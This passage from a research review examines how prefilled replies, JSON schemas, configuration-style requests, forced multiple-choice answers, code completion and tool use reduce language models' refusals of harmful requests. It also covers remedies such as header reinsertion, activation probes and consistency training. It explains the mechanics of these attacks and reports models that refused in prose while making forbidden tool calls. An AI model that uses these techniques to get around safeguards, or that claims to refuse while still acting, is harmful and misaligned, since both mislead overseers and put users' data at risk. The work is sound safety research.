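Here q is a harmful request, r a safe reply and r̂ a harmful one. The first term resembles Qi's recovery examples and trains the model to give the safe reply after a harmful opening of random length k. The second term trains the model to output "sorry" after every token of the harmful reply, so a 300-token reply trains it to stop at 300 points. The researchers mixed 3,000 harmful requests with 60,000 ordinary instructions.

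Across six kinds of attack, Llama 3 70B had an average harmful compliance rate of 70.6% after standard refusal training and 8.8% after the new method. Its average helpfulness score fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. For a Mistral model, the paper reports a fall in harmful compliance from 79.1% to 8.7%, but its figures for the six attacks average 77.1% and 12.6%, which is still a large improvement.

One of the six tests is a more direct test of the conversational frame than a prefill, because it leaves out the chat template and presents the request as text to complete. With standard refusal training, Llama 3 70B produced harmful content in 95.0% of these cases, compared with 4.0% after Decoupled Refusal Training. Training the model to stop partway through a reply therefore also helped when no reply was marked. This is consistent with the training having tied refusal more closely to the text being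 written, but the model could still be reacting to harmful wording rather than harm. The helpfulness tests covered maths, general knowledge and everyday instructions, so they do not measure how often the model stops in the middle of a harmless answer that sounds dangerous.

### Putting the assistant header back in mid-reply

*Any-Depth Alignment*, from October 2025, tests, without changing a model's weights, whether it already has the ability to refuse later in a reply. To get long harmful texts, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to be misaligned and had it write replies averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models with the first part of each reply, up to 2,500 tokens, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal.

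Prefilling the start of the answer sharply reduced refusal in almost every case. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal in several open models from about 100% to under 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill and, with longer prefills, roughly 0–15% across four test sets. Training on recovery examples helped, but not nearly enough at a depth of 500 tokens, where a Gemma 2 9B model trained on them refused between 47% and 61% of requests and the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The gain was also fragile, since 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut refusal after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

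The paper's first remedy is to show the model the assistant header again. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software copies the text so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers directly control Claude's template tokens. They instead added a second assistant message after the prefill, containing only the word "assistant", which caused a new header to appear. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate went back up to at least 90% at every depth on all four test sets, with the harmful text still present in full and the weights unchanged.

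The second remedy requires no extra writing. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, uses those at an inserted header token to classify whether the reply so far is harmful. The researchers trained it on the first 500 tokens of replies, sampling every 25 tokens, and it correctly classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples. It then detected close to 100% of harmful prefills in all the open models at depths up to 2,500 tokens, five times the maximum depth in its training data.

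The same kind of probe did clearly worse on the last ordinary token of the reply than on tokens from the header. It also did worse on an inserted newline, so a pause alone does not explain the header's advantage.

This result may be partly due to style. The harmful training texts came from the same misaligned GPT model as the test prefills, and the benign ones came from elsewhere, so a probe could score well by recognising that model's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked on replies that the tested models wrote themselves under other attacks. For Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the average success rate of four such attacks on AdvBench requests from 76.5% to 2.0%, and it flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts.

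### Why this looks like gated refusal

The results fit gated refusal better than the idea that models lose track of the harm once a reply is under way. In gated refusal, the model registers the harm as it writes, but it doesn't decide whether to refuse until a new header prompts it to. If the model had lost track of the harm, a new header would have had little effect. Recognizing harm and refusing can also occur separately, as shown by a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that model's output). It often failed to refuse even after a new header, although the probe detected the harm in its activations nearly every time.

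The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 on one harmful prompt. Internal features associated with refusal were barely active during the harmful reply and spiked when the header reappeared. This is a single example, and the tool that identified the features came from the base model rather than the chat model. Probes, like all activation methods, also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

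With prefilled answers, refusal depends on something narrower than the conversational frame, namely whether the model freely chooses the first words of its reply. A prefilled reply still has a user, an assistant and a chat template, and usually the assistant's prose style. If a model can lose most of its refusals under these conditions, refusal tests that let the model open its own reply cover only the most favourable case.

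### Or does the model just carry on?

Inserting a header returns the model to the position where training taught it to refuse, and it also ends the reply that the model was in the middle of. Refusal might come back because that reply has ended. In ordinary text, a writer who has started to answer a question usually goes on answering it, and pretraining teaches models to expect this. If this explanation is right, a prefill works mainly because the model tends to continue an answer that has already begun. It would override any other tendency in the same way, and we would learn little about refusal in particular from it.

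This pressure exists even where no harm is at stake. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven paraphrases, then prefilled reasoning that favoured the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view in 48.6% of cases. In the rest, it went along with a preference it had consistently rejected when asked directly.

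*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tests the consistency explanation on harmful requests, mostly in small models. A brief affirmative prefill cut the refusal rate of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked attention from the first few tokens of the continuation to the prefill. This raised the refusal rate to 24% and lowered the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

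Kwon repeated the experiment on Qwen's base model. The same block reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. Because the prefill has the same kind of influence on a model without chat training, Kwon concludes that this influence is mostly ordinary conditioning on earlier text. Safety training seems to determine what happens once the influence weakens. The chat model moved about eight times as large a share of the probability lost from compliance to refusal words as the base model did.

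Qwen is an awkward choice for this control because Kwon treats the base model as having no refusal behaviour to restore, yet a Qwen base model refused nearly every harmful request in Peng and colleagues' tests. The small shift towards refusal words suggests that this did not matter much here, but an older base model such as Pythia would be a better choice.

### A control that would separate the two

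The most informative control is a neutral opening that is the same length as the affirmative one but doesn't commit the model to answering. If refusal is tied to the first position in the turn, any prefilled opening should suppress it. If the affirmative opening works mainly because the model stays consistent with what it has already said, the model should refuse again after a neutral opening.

Kwon reports a small version of this test. With an opening that only acknowledged the request, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. The model normally refuses nearly all such requests, and it refuses almost none after an affirmative opening. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Losing the first position reduces refusal considerably by itself, and a commitment to comply removes most of what is left. The exact split deserves little weight because it comes from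 one small model and one phrase, and that phrase may be more common before answers than before refusals.

The neutral opening also must not set the subject of the reply. When Kwon began the reply to a harmful request with the first words of a poem introduction, the model rarely refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions because it wrote about something else. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded this result as a safety failure.

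A second control would measure consistency pressure on harmless questions, as Wang and colleagues did, but with the same model and prefill length as for the harmful questions. If the model returned to its usual answer on harmless questions much more often than it returned to refusal on harmful ones, consistency would explain only part of the effect. The comparison requires harmless answers that the model holds about as firmly as its refusals, and it probably doesn't hold a preference for indie games that firmly.

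Newer models can sometimes tell that a prefill is not their own, which complicates prefill experiments. Given transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it had not written the earlier messages. In the preference tests, it never denied writing text that it had written. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it departed from the prefill. Prefills written in the tested model's own style would reduce the problem, but *Any-Depth Alignment* used a GPT model's prose for every model, including Claude.

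However much of the effect comes from the pressure to continue, training can reduce that pressure. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B to give the same reply with a prefill as without one, even when this meant breaking with the prefilled text. After training on outputs, the amount by which a prefill raised the compliance rate fell to 0.0% across 50 prefill attacks. Three other methods, which match internal activations instead of outputs, gave almost no training signal, probably because a prefill comes after the request and so does not change the model's activations on the request. For the same reason, a prefill cannot weaken a model's initial reading of the request as harmful.

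Gating and consistency are therefore compatible. Gating means that the model has information about the harm but does not refuse, and consistency is one possible reason why. The evidence fits less well with a plain frame-bound account, in which the recognition of harm itself fades.

### Which providers still allow prefill

Outside researchers can now run these tests on fewer commercial models because Anthropic, which once promoted prefill, has withdrawn it from its newer ones. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April release note from the software maker Agno, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill on any of those services. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 may get an error if it sends a prefill to Haiku 5.5, released in October. They also say that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one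 of the last models released before the change, will be retired on November 30.

Prefill remains available elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted it through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, an undated software guide, shows DeepSeek's interface continuing a prefilled reply. No provider can prevent prefill with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues.

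Researchers can also insert a complete earlier assistant message, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. But this is a different test, because the model then starts a new turn with a new header, which is where *Any-Depth Alignment* found that refusal returns.

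## JSON, schemas and multiple-choice answers

A required output format can also restrict how a reply begins. A program that reads JSON needs the reply to start with a bracket or brace, so the reply cannot start with "I'm sorry". Structured formats can be used in several ways, with different implications for refusal. A user can write the request itself in JSON or in YAML, a similar notation common in configuration files. A user can write in ordinary prose and ask for the reply in JSON. Or a developer can use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break the required format.

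| Where the structure is | What the model can still write | What a lower refusal rate could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Anything, including an ordinary refusal | Refusal depends partly on the form of the request |
| The requested reply | Anything, though a prose refusal breaks the format instruction | Refusal depends on the style of the reply, or the format instruction outweighs it |
| Constrained decoding | Only text that fits the format | Possibly nothing about the model, if no refusal fits |

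Researchers can move from one row to another without noticing. *ExtractBench* (2026) notes that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rely on constrained decoding, whereas a format description in the prompt is only an instruction. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) studies only prompt instructions, partly because the companies' structured-output modes differ in how strictly they enforce a format.

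### How a schema can make refusal impossible

A schema is a formal description of what a JSON record must contain. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out constrained decoding as a loop. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next, removes all the others, and lets the model choose from what is left. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probabilities as

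$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, V_C is the set of allowed tokens at that point, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the rest. Dividing by Z_t makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose someone asks how much water their houseplant needs but forgets to say which plant it is. The sensible reply is that the model can't tell. The developer, however, has set this schema:

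```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "plant": {"enum": ["fern", "cactus"]},
    "litres_per_week": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["plant", "litres_per_week"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose a schema requires a JSON object containing only the name of one of two plants and a number. The model might give a probability of 0.97 to opening with "I", as in "I can't tell which plant you have", and 0.001 to opening with a brace. The schema requires the brace, so the software masks every other opening and the brace's probability rises to 1. At the plant's name, the model might give 0.02 to "fern" and 0.01 to "cactus", which masking turns into 0.67 and 0.33. The finished record looks like an ordinary answer and doesn't show that, without the schema, the model would have had a 97% chance of declining to guess.

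The same thing happens to a refusal when the request is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the schema allows it. If the schema excludes the answer, its probability drops to zero. They were writing about accuracy on tasks such as maths problems, but a schema can also allow or exclude a refusal. Under a schema like the one above, even a model that would otherwise refuse every harmful request and no others would fill in the record every time.

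How easily a model can refuse depends on the fields it has to fill in. A free-text field can hold "I can't help with this", but a number, a true-or-false value or a fixed list of choices cannot. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires every field to be present but lets developers permit an empty value, so the model has a crude way to withhold information. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON without enforcing a schema, so a model could add an "error" field and refuse there. Developers can also include a field that records whether the model declined.

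Even when a schema includes a free-text field, the model has to write a brace and a field name before it can refuse. That resembles the neutral prefill in Kwon's experiment, which reduced refusal without committing the model to an answer. Some of the drop in refusal under a schema could therefore occur because the model can't choose how its reply starts, even if JSON itself had no effect.

Unlike simple masking, commercial services allow a refusal that breaks the schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema and has its own stop reason, a label for why the reply ended. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, because they need not follow the schema. This makes refusals easier to count, but the counts may not reflect the model alone. OpenAI's guide attributes refusals to its models in one place, but a comment in its sample code attributes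 them to "the OpenAI safety system". Anthropic also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so turning on its structured outputs changes what the model reads as well as what it can write.

A model's compliance under a schema is therefore weak evidence about what it learned from refusal training, unless the schema or the surrounding software gives the model a way to refuse. Without one, an experiment that uses plain masking on an open-weight model mostly measures the effect of the mask.

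### Requests written like configuration files

When only the request is structured, the model can still refuse in prose. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (April 2026) compares malicious requests in prose with versions in JSON, the configuration formats YAML and TOML, and S-expressions (the nested brackets used in Lisp). Llama 3.1 8B refused the structured versions substantially less often, even though the words were the same. A model that responded only to alarming vocabulary should have refused both versions about equally often.

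XML, which puts text between opening and closing tags, did not fit the pattern, so structure in general cannot be the cause. Perhaps XML seems less like a configuration file to the model because web pages use similar tags around ordinary prose, but this is a guess.

The other four formats produced similar activations. The study computed a "config vs. prose" direction as the difference between the average activations for configuration formats and for prose. Steering the model along this direction suppressed refusal, and stronger steering suppressed it more. The direction was largely orthogonal to the usual refusal directions, so format may lower refusal partly through a separate mechanism.

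Refusal also fell in Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium. Of the three model families, some complied instead and others evaded the request. A model that receives a block of settings may not treat it as a request, and might describe or tidy the file instead.

The study is a first version, labelled as a draft, on Zenodo, a repository that hosts papers without reviewing them. The abstract describes the fall in refusal as substantial but gives no refusal rates or sample sizes. The matched wording, the steering test and the two further models make the result worth taking seriously, but the study is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect.

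Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They kept the user's request in prose and changed only the descriptions of software tools, from JSON schemas to plain text with nearly the same information. Their data paired 400 harmful requests with benign rewrites. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scored requests along a refusal direction taken from ordinary chat. The probability that a harmful request scored higher than a benign one was 0.740 with schemas and 0.885 with plain text, where 0.5 is chance. Plain text also improved the separation between harmful and benign requests in Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Replacing the meaningful words in the schemas with invented ones had little effect, so the form of the descriptions seems to matter more than their content.

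Pan and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, switching to schemas moved activations against the refusal direction in every layer, whereas the Zenodo study found that the direction it examined was largely unrelated to refusal. Both results can be true if the movement against the refusal direction is consistent but small. The studies also formatted different text, one the request itself and the other the tool descriptions around it.

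Testing benign requests matters here as much as in chat. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives an example from encoded prompts, another unusual input format, where a 99% refusal rate on harmful requests could mean that Llama 3.1 8B recognised the harm or that it refused anything encoded. The paper also found that its refusal judge counted replies as refusals when they only repeated the input. A judge could easily make the same mistake with configuration files.

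### Free text and JSON replies

Comparisons of free-text and JSON replies mostly cover harmless tasks, where constrained decoding itself has little effect. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three commercial models on 115 items, with the same schema in the prompt and enforcement either on or off. Enforcement changed the share of correct field values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most reported accuracy losses to differences in prompts and output formats between the conditions, rather than to constrained decoding itself. However, *ExtractBench* found that accuracy can fall with large or deeply nested schemas.

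*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) is closer to a test of judgement. It examines whether emotional stories sway models that must approve or deny a case under set rules. Across eight models and 5,760 trials, the stories had almost no effect in either format, shifting decisions by −0.8% in free text and −0.5% in JSON. The correct decision was always one of the two options.

These results make it unlikely that JSON syntax badly damages a model's judgement in general. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because most schemas don't include it as a possible reply, so a model could judge a request correctly and still have no way to object.

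### When every answer is harmful

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how a restricted set of answers affects models' responses to harmful requests. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. Each asks how to do something harmful and comes with four harmful answers. They presented each question in seven formats. The first was the open question alone. The next four added, in turn, the answers, a label calling the text a multiple-choice question, a request to choose, and a request to explain the choice. The last two asked for more detail. No software restricted the replies, so the models could always refuse in prose.

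The study covers 14 models from 2024 and 2025. Its harmful compliance rate includes replies that help with the original request and replies that endorse a harmful option by writing more than its letter. The table gives this rate for the English questions. The last column comes from a later test that added a refusal as a fifth answer.

| Model | Open question | Choose and explain | Choose and explain, with a refusal option |
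|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The models did more than pick letters, because the increase also appears under a stricter measure that counts only replies with workable steps or other information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. Averaged across all the models, this measure rose from 5.0% for open questions to 51.7% for the choose-and-explain format in English, and from 4.7% to 53.4% in Chinese.

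These results do not show that refusal depends on register. When a model chooses an option and explains its choice, it is still an assistant writing explanatory prose to a user, with the usual chat template. The task changed, and so did the harmful material in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate these causes. With GPT-4o on the Chinese questions, dropping the request for an explanation barely changed the rate (31.0% to 30.0%), but removing the four answers reduced it to 8.7%. They then kept the harmful question but replaced the answers with plausible, harmless ones. Across four models, the stricter measure had ranged from 26.7% to 71.0% and fell to at most 2.0%, although the models still chose an answer in most cases. The multiple-choice format alone therefore does not produce dangerous replies. But replacing the answers changed two things at once, since it removed harmful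 text from the prompt and gave the model a safe way to finish the task.

### Adding a way to decline

The refusal option is a cleaner test because it leaves the question and the four harmful answers unchanged. For five of the six models in the table, it removed nearly all of the added compliance. Those models evidently had enough information about the harm to choose refusal when it was listed. Gated refusal predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if the format had stopped the models from recognizing harm.

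Even without a refusal option, the models could have ignored the choices and refused in prose, so they were not forced to comply. Llama 3.1 8B refused in prose for 33.3% of the questions even when the refusal option was present, and chose that option in only 2.0% of cases. The added option may also work as a reminder that refusing is appropriate. A safety-oriented system prompt alone reduced GPT-4o's rate to 1.3%, the same as with the refusal option, so a reminder is enough for at least that model. Because this test used only harmful questions, it does not show how often models would choose the refusal option for benign ones.

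A model can still refuse when a multiple-choice question lists only harmful answers, whereas the mask used in constrained decoding makes an ordinary refusal impossible. Refusing the multiple-choice question means departing from the assigned task, and training can affect how readily a model does that.

Asking for more detail often brought some refusal back. On the Chinese questions, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 78.0% when it had to choose and explain, but 6.0% when it also had to describe the process. Qwen3-Max's rate fell from 65.7% to 20.3%. The recovery was weaker in English, where Llama's rate was still 49.7%. Perhaps asking for a concrete procedure makes the harm more obvious, or perhaps it looks more like the harmful how-to questions in refusal training. Chen and colleagues caution that their formats vary both the pressure to choose and the detail requested, so comparing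 them cannot isolate one cause.

### Reasoning and machine-written questions

Reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce harmful compliance. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with its thinking mode on and off. On the Chinese choose-and-explain questions, thinking lowered harmful compliance from 96.0% to 86.7%. In English, it raised compliance considerably in some formats. When the prompt merely labelled the text as a multiple-choice question, thinking raised the rate from 63.7% to 95.0%. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, had some of the lowest rates in the study, but it differs from Qwen in so many other ways that its result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

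Even the strongest models did much worse on model-written questions. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 Chinese questions each. On the GPT-5 set, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 5.3% of the questions in open form and 99.7% in the choose-and-explain format. GPT-5's compliance rose from 5.3% to 82.7%.

Claude's rate was already 91.3% when the answers appeared without an instruction to choose one, so the forced choice cannot be the main cause for these questions. Seeing possible answers may be enough to turn the task into comparing them. The machine-written questions may also be milder or more ambiguous than the human-written ones, and Chen and colleagues applied only the broader measure to them, so a rate near 100% does not mean that nearly every reply contained usable instructions.

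### Teaching refusal in a new format

Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in Llama 3.1 8B through training. They first trained it only on harmful choose-and-explain questions paired with refusals, and the model began to refuse benign multiple-choice questions too. It had learned to associate refusal with the format, since every training example in that format ended in refusal.

They then trained the model on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 benign questions with ordinary answers, all in the same format. They tested it on 60 new questions of each kind.

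| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal of benign questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers to benign questions | 86.7% | 93.3% |

With the benign examples included, the model could not use format to decide when to refuse, so it had to rely on some other difference between the two sets. That difference could be harm, but it could also be topic or wording, which the pilot did not vary separately. With only 60 harmful test questions, the observed zero is also compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 5%.

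Ordinary training data can weaken a model's safety. In *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響*, Okuda and Tsuruoka fine-tuned Llama on data with the same meaning in different formats. Highly formal formats such as JSON damaged its safety most. A training method that learns format separately from content reduced the damage, and they suggest that overfitting to format is one cause.

A model can thus learn to refuse more or less often in a given format, depending on the training examples that use it. The pilot tested the repaired Llama model on new questions only in the format it had trained on, so it did not show whether the model's refusals would carry over to a JSON record, or even to a multiple-choice question with different instructions.

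## Code completion and tool calls

In the multiple-choice experiments, models still wrote for a human reader. Code and tool calls usually go to a machine that runs them, so harmful output can do damage before anyone reads it. In 2024, researchers who wrote harmful requests as code found that models' safety weakened as the input moved further from natural language. But coding tasks and tool calls differ from chat questions in more than form.

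### Malicious code as something to finish

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on two ways of asking for malicious code. Some prompts described a program in prose and asked for the code. Others supplied malicious code and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate it into another programming language. On average, the models refused 40.4% of the prose prompts and 11.5% of the prompts that contained code. ChatGPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.9% to 8.9%. The models received their usual chat templates throughout, and every prompt asked for code, so neither the template nor the output format can explain the difference.

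Wording explains a good part of it. Some versions of the prose prompts used words such as "virus" or "attack", while others described the same kind of behaviour without them.

| Task | Average refusal rate | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from prose, with alarming words | 60.8% | 75.0% |
| Write a program from prose, without them | 28.4% | 35.3% |
| Complete malicious code | 15.4% | 13.0% |
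| Translate malicious code | 7.3% | 4.4% |

Removing the alarming words lowered the average refusal rate by 32 percentage points, and switching from those plain descriptions to code completion lowered it by another 13. The prompts were not matched program by program, so these differences are only rough estimates of how much wording and code completion each affect refusal.

The completion task also raises a problem for the idea of content-bound refusal, because it is unclear which content should count. The missing code averaged 3.8 lines and could be harmless in isolation, but Chen and colleagues counted any completion as harmful because it helped produce a working malicious program. A model that judged only the lines it was about to write might complete them without overlooking anything harmful in them. This explanation does not apply to translation, where the model writes out the whole program,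 yet the models refused translation even less often.

Later benchmarks do not all agree. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025. In one of them, RedCode, models showed the reverse pattern, rejecting risky instructions less often in natural language than in code. Another, JAWS-Bench, gave the prose prompts from *RMCBench* to coding agents, models that can edit and run files. The agents accepted 61% of these requests in an empty workspace. When the workspace contained part of a malicious program, about 71% to 75% of attempts succeeded. This resembles the gap between prose and code completion, but the tasks again differ in more than format.

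Young and Moody warn against comparing refusal rates across the thirteen collections, which use different prompts, categories and scoring methods. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) notes that benchmarks often mix requests for working malware with requests to explain how malware works. A model may refuse the two at very different rates, which a single overall rate hides.

In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but refused matched requests for working code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often, depending on the model. If refusal depended on harmful content, the models should, if anything, have refused the code requests more often, because a working program is ready to use and an explanation is not. The result is better evidence than *RMCBench* for an effect of output form, although the gap may also reflect coding models'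 extensive training in writing whatever program the user describes.

Alarming words can cause models to refuse legitimate requests, as in XSTest. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* that when a technical task cannot be finished without harmful text, models can produce text they would refuse to write if asked directly.

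### What counts as refusing a tool call

A tool call names a function and supplies its inputs, such as a calendar function and a date. In the studies below, models could write prose, call a tool or do both, so constrained decoding did not force them to make a call.

A model can refuse by making no tool call, or by making one that leaves out the harmful part. It can also decline in prose and make the harmful call anyway. A test that checks only the prose would count this as a refusal.

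Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. In February 2026 they tested six models that were then at or near the frontier, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company, a bank and a law firm. The tools returned invented records with planted personal data. Some requests were plain and others used known jailbreak techniques. For each conversation x, the GAP metric is

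$$\text{GAP}(x) = R(x)\,[1 - P(x)]\,F(x)$$

where R is 1 if the model's final reply contains a refusal, P is 1 if that reply reveals planted personal data, and F is 1 if the model attempted any forbidden tool call. GAP is therefore 1 only when the model refuses in its reply, keeps the data out of it and has still attempted a forbidden call.

The experiment used three system prompts: a neutral one, a safety prompt that told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one that encouraged it to use tools freely. The table shows how often each model avoided forbidden calls, and its GAP rate under the safety prompt.

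| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tools | GAP rate, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

Even with the safety prompt, the six models produced 219 GAP cases, or about 5% of conversations. Under that prompt, the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 conversations where it refused (79.3%).

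### Did the model refuse before or after it saw the data?

The 219 GAP cases do not necessarily involve two conflicting decisions about the same information, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal only in the final reply, after all tool calls had finished. A model could have fetched a record, seen that it was confidential, and then declined to pass it on. They acknowledge this but answer that in a real system the query would already have run, which is a fair point about risk.

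*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement, because it counts refusals that a tool's output can't have caused. Seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, had a tool that fetches a web page. Each request supplied a page address and asked the model to use that page for a harmful task. In 33.6% of the cases where a model made the call, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before it had seen the page. The share ranged from 0% for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

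When given a benign request to summarise the same page, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 8% to 90% for harmful requests. So the content of a request often affects whether a model calls a tool, and refusal can persist outside prose. To find out which content mattered, Nawal and colleagues replaced or removed different parts of each harmful request. Neutralising the requested action changed the call rate by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for neutralising the topic. These edits also changed the vocabulary, so the results do not prove that the models were responding to harm.

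A model that makes no tool call has not necessarily refused the request. Mistral 7B rarely fetched the page, and in 64.5% of the cases where it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from memory.

### Is avoiding tools the same as being safe?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the other models in *Mind the GAP*. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of conversations. In conversations with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make.

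That may be too harsh. Making no call is the most natural way to refuse a harmful action. In most of the simulated workplaces, any call to a tool that accessed data counted as forbidden, so once a model started using tools, it had few ways to score as safe. To decide between the two readings, we would need to know how often Claude used tools for permitted requests.

DeepSeek's results show why the concern is still reasonable. It avoided forbidden calls more often when the prompt encouraged tool use (50%) than when the prompt was neutral (21%). But the share of conversations in which it made no call at all also rose, from 7% to 35%. Counting only conversations with calls removes most of the improvement.

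Claude's failures look more like gated refusal. In 222 of its 254 unsafe conversations, its written reasoning acknowledged the risk before it made the tool call. The exact number is doubtful, because it comes from a keyword search that Cartagena and Teixeira describe as exploratory. In one case, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to go along, but then requested four sets of credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper. It recognised that the request was harmful and left the decision to refuse to those controls.

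Every conversation in this benchmark came with tools. It therefore doesn't measure whether a model would have refused the same request in ordinary chat.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in October in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched triples. Each triple presents the same request as a chat message without tools, as an ordinary message with tools, and as a message with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the requests are harmful and half are benign.

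Each of the four fields has five tools, and each tool has one forbidden action, for 20 in total. Simple programs check for these actions by inspecting a call's inputs. For example, a call to retrieve a patient's record is unsafe if it requests protected health information. These checks flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools.

The main measure, conditioned divergence, counts only harmful requests that the model refused in chat:

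$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}|}{|T_R|}$$

T_R is the set of triples whose chat version the model refused, and m is either the normal or the high-pressure version with tools. If a model refused 100 requests in chat and made unsafe calls for 20 of them when it had tools, its conditioned divergence would be 20%. A model cannot get a high score just by refusing rarely in chat.

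The table gives the results with normal prompting. The last column, calculated from the paper's totals, shows how often each model made an unsafe call for requests it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call with no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
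| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

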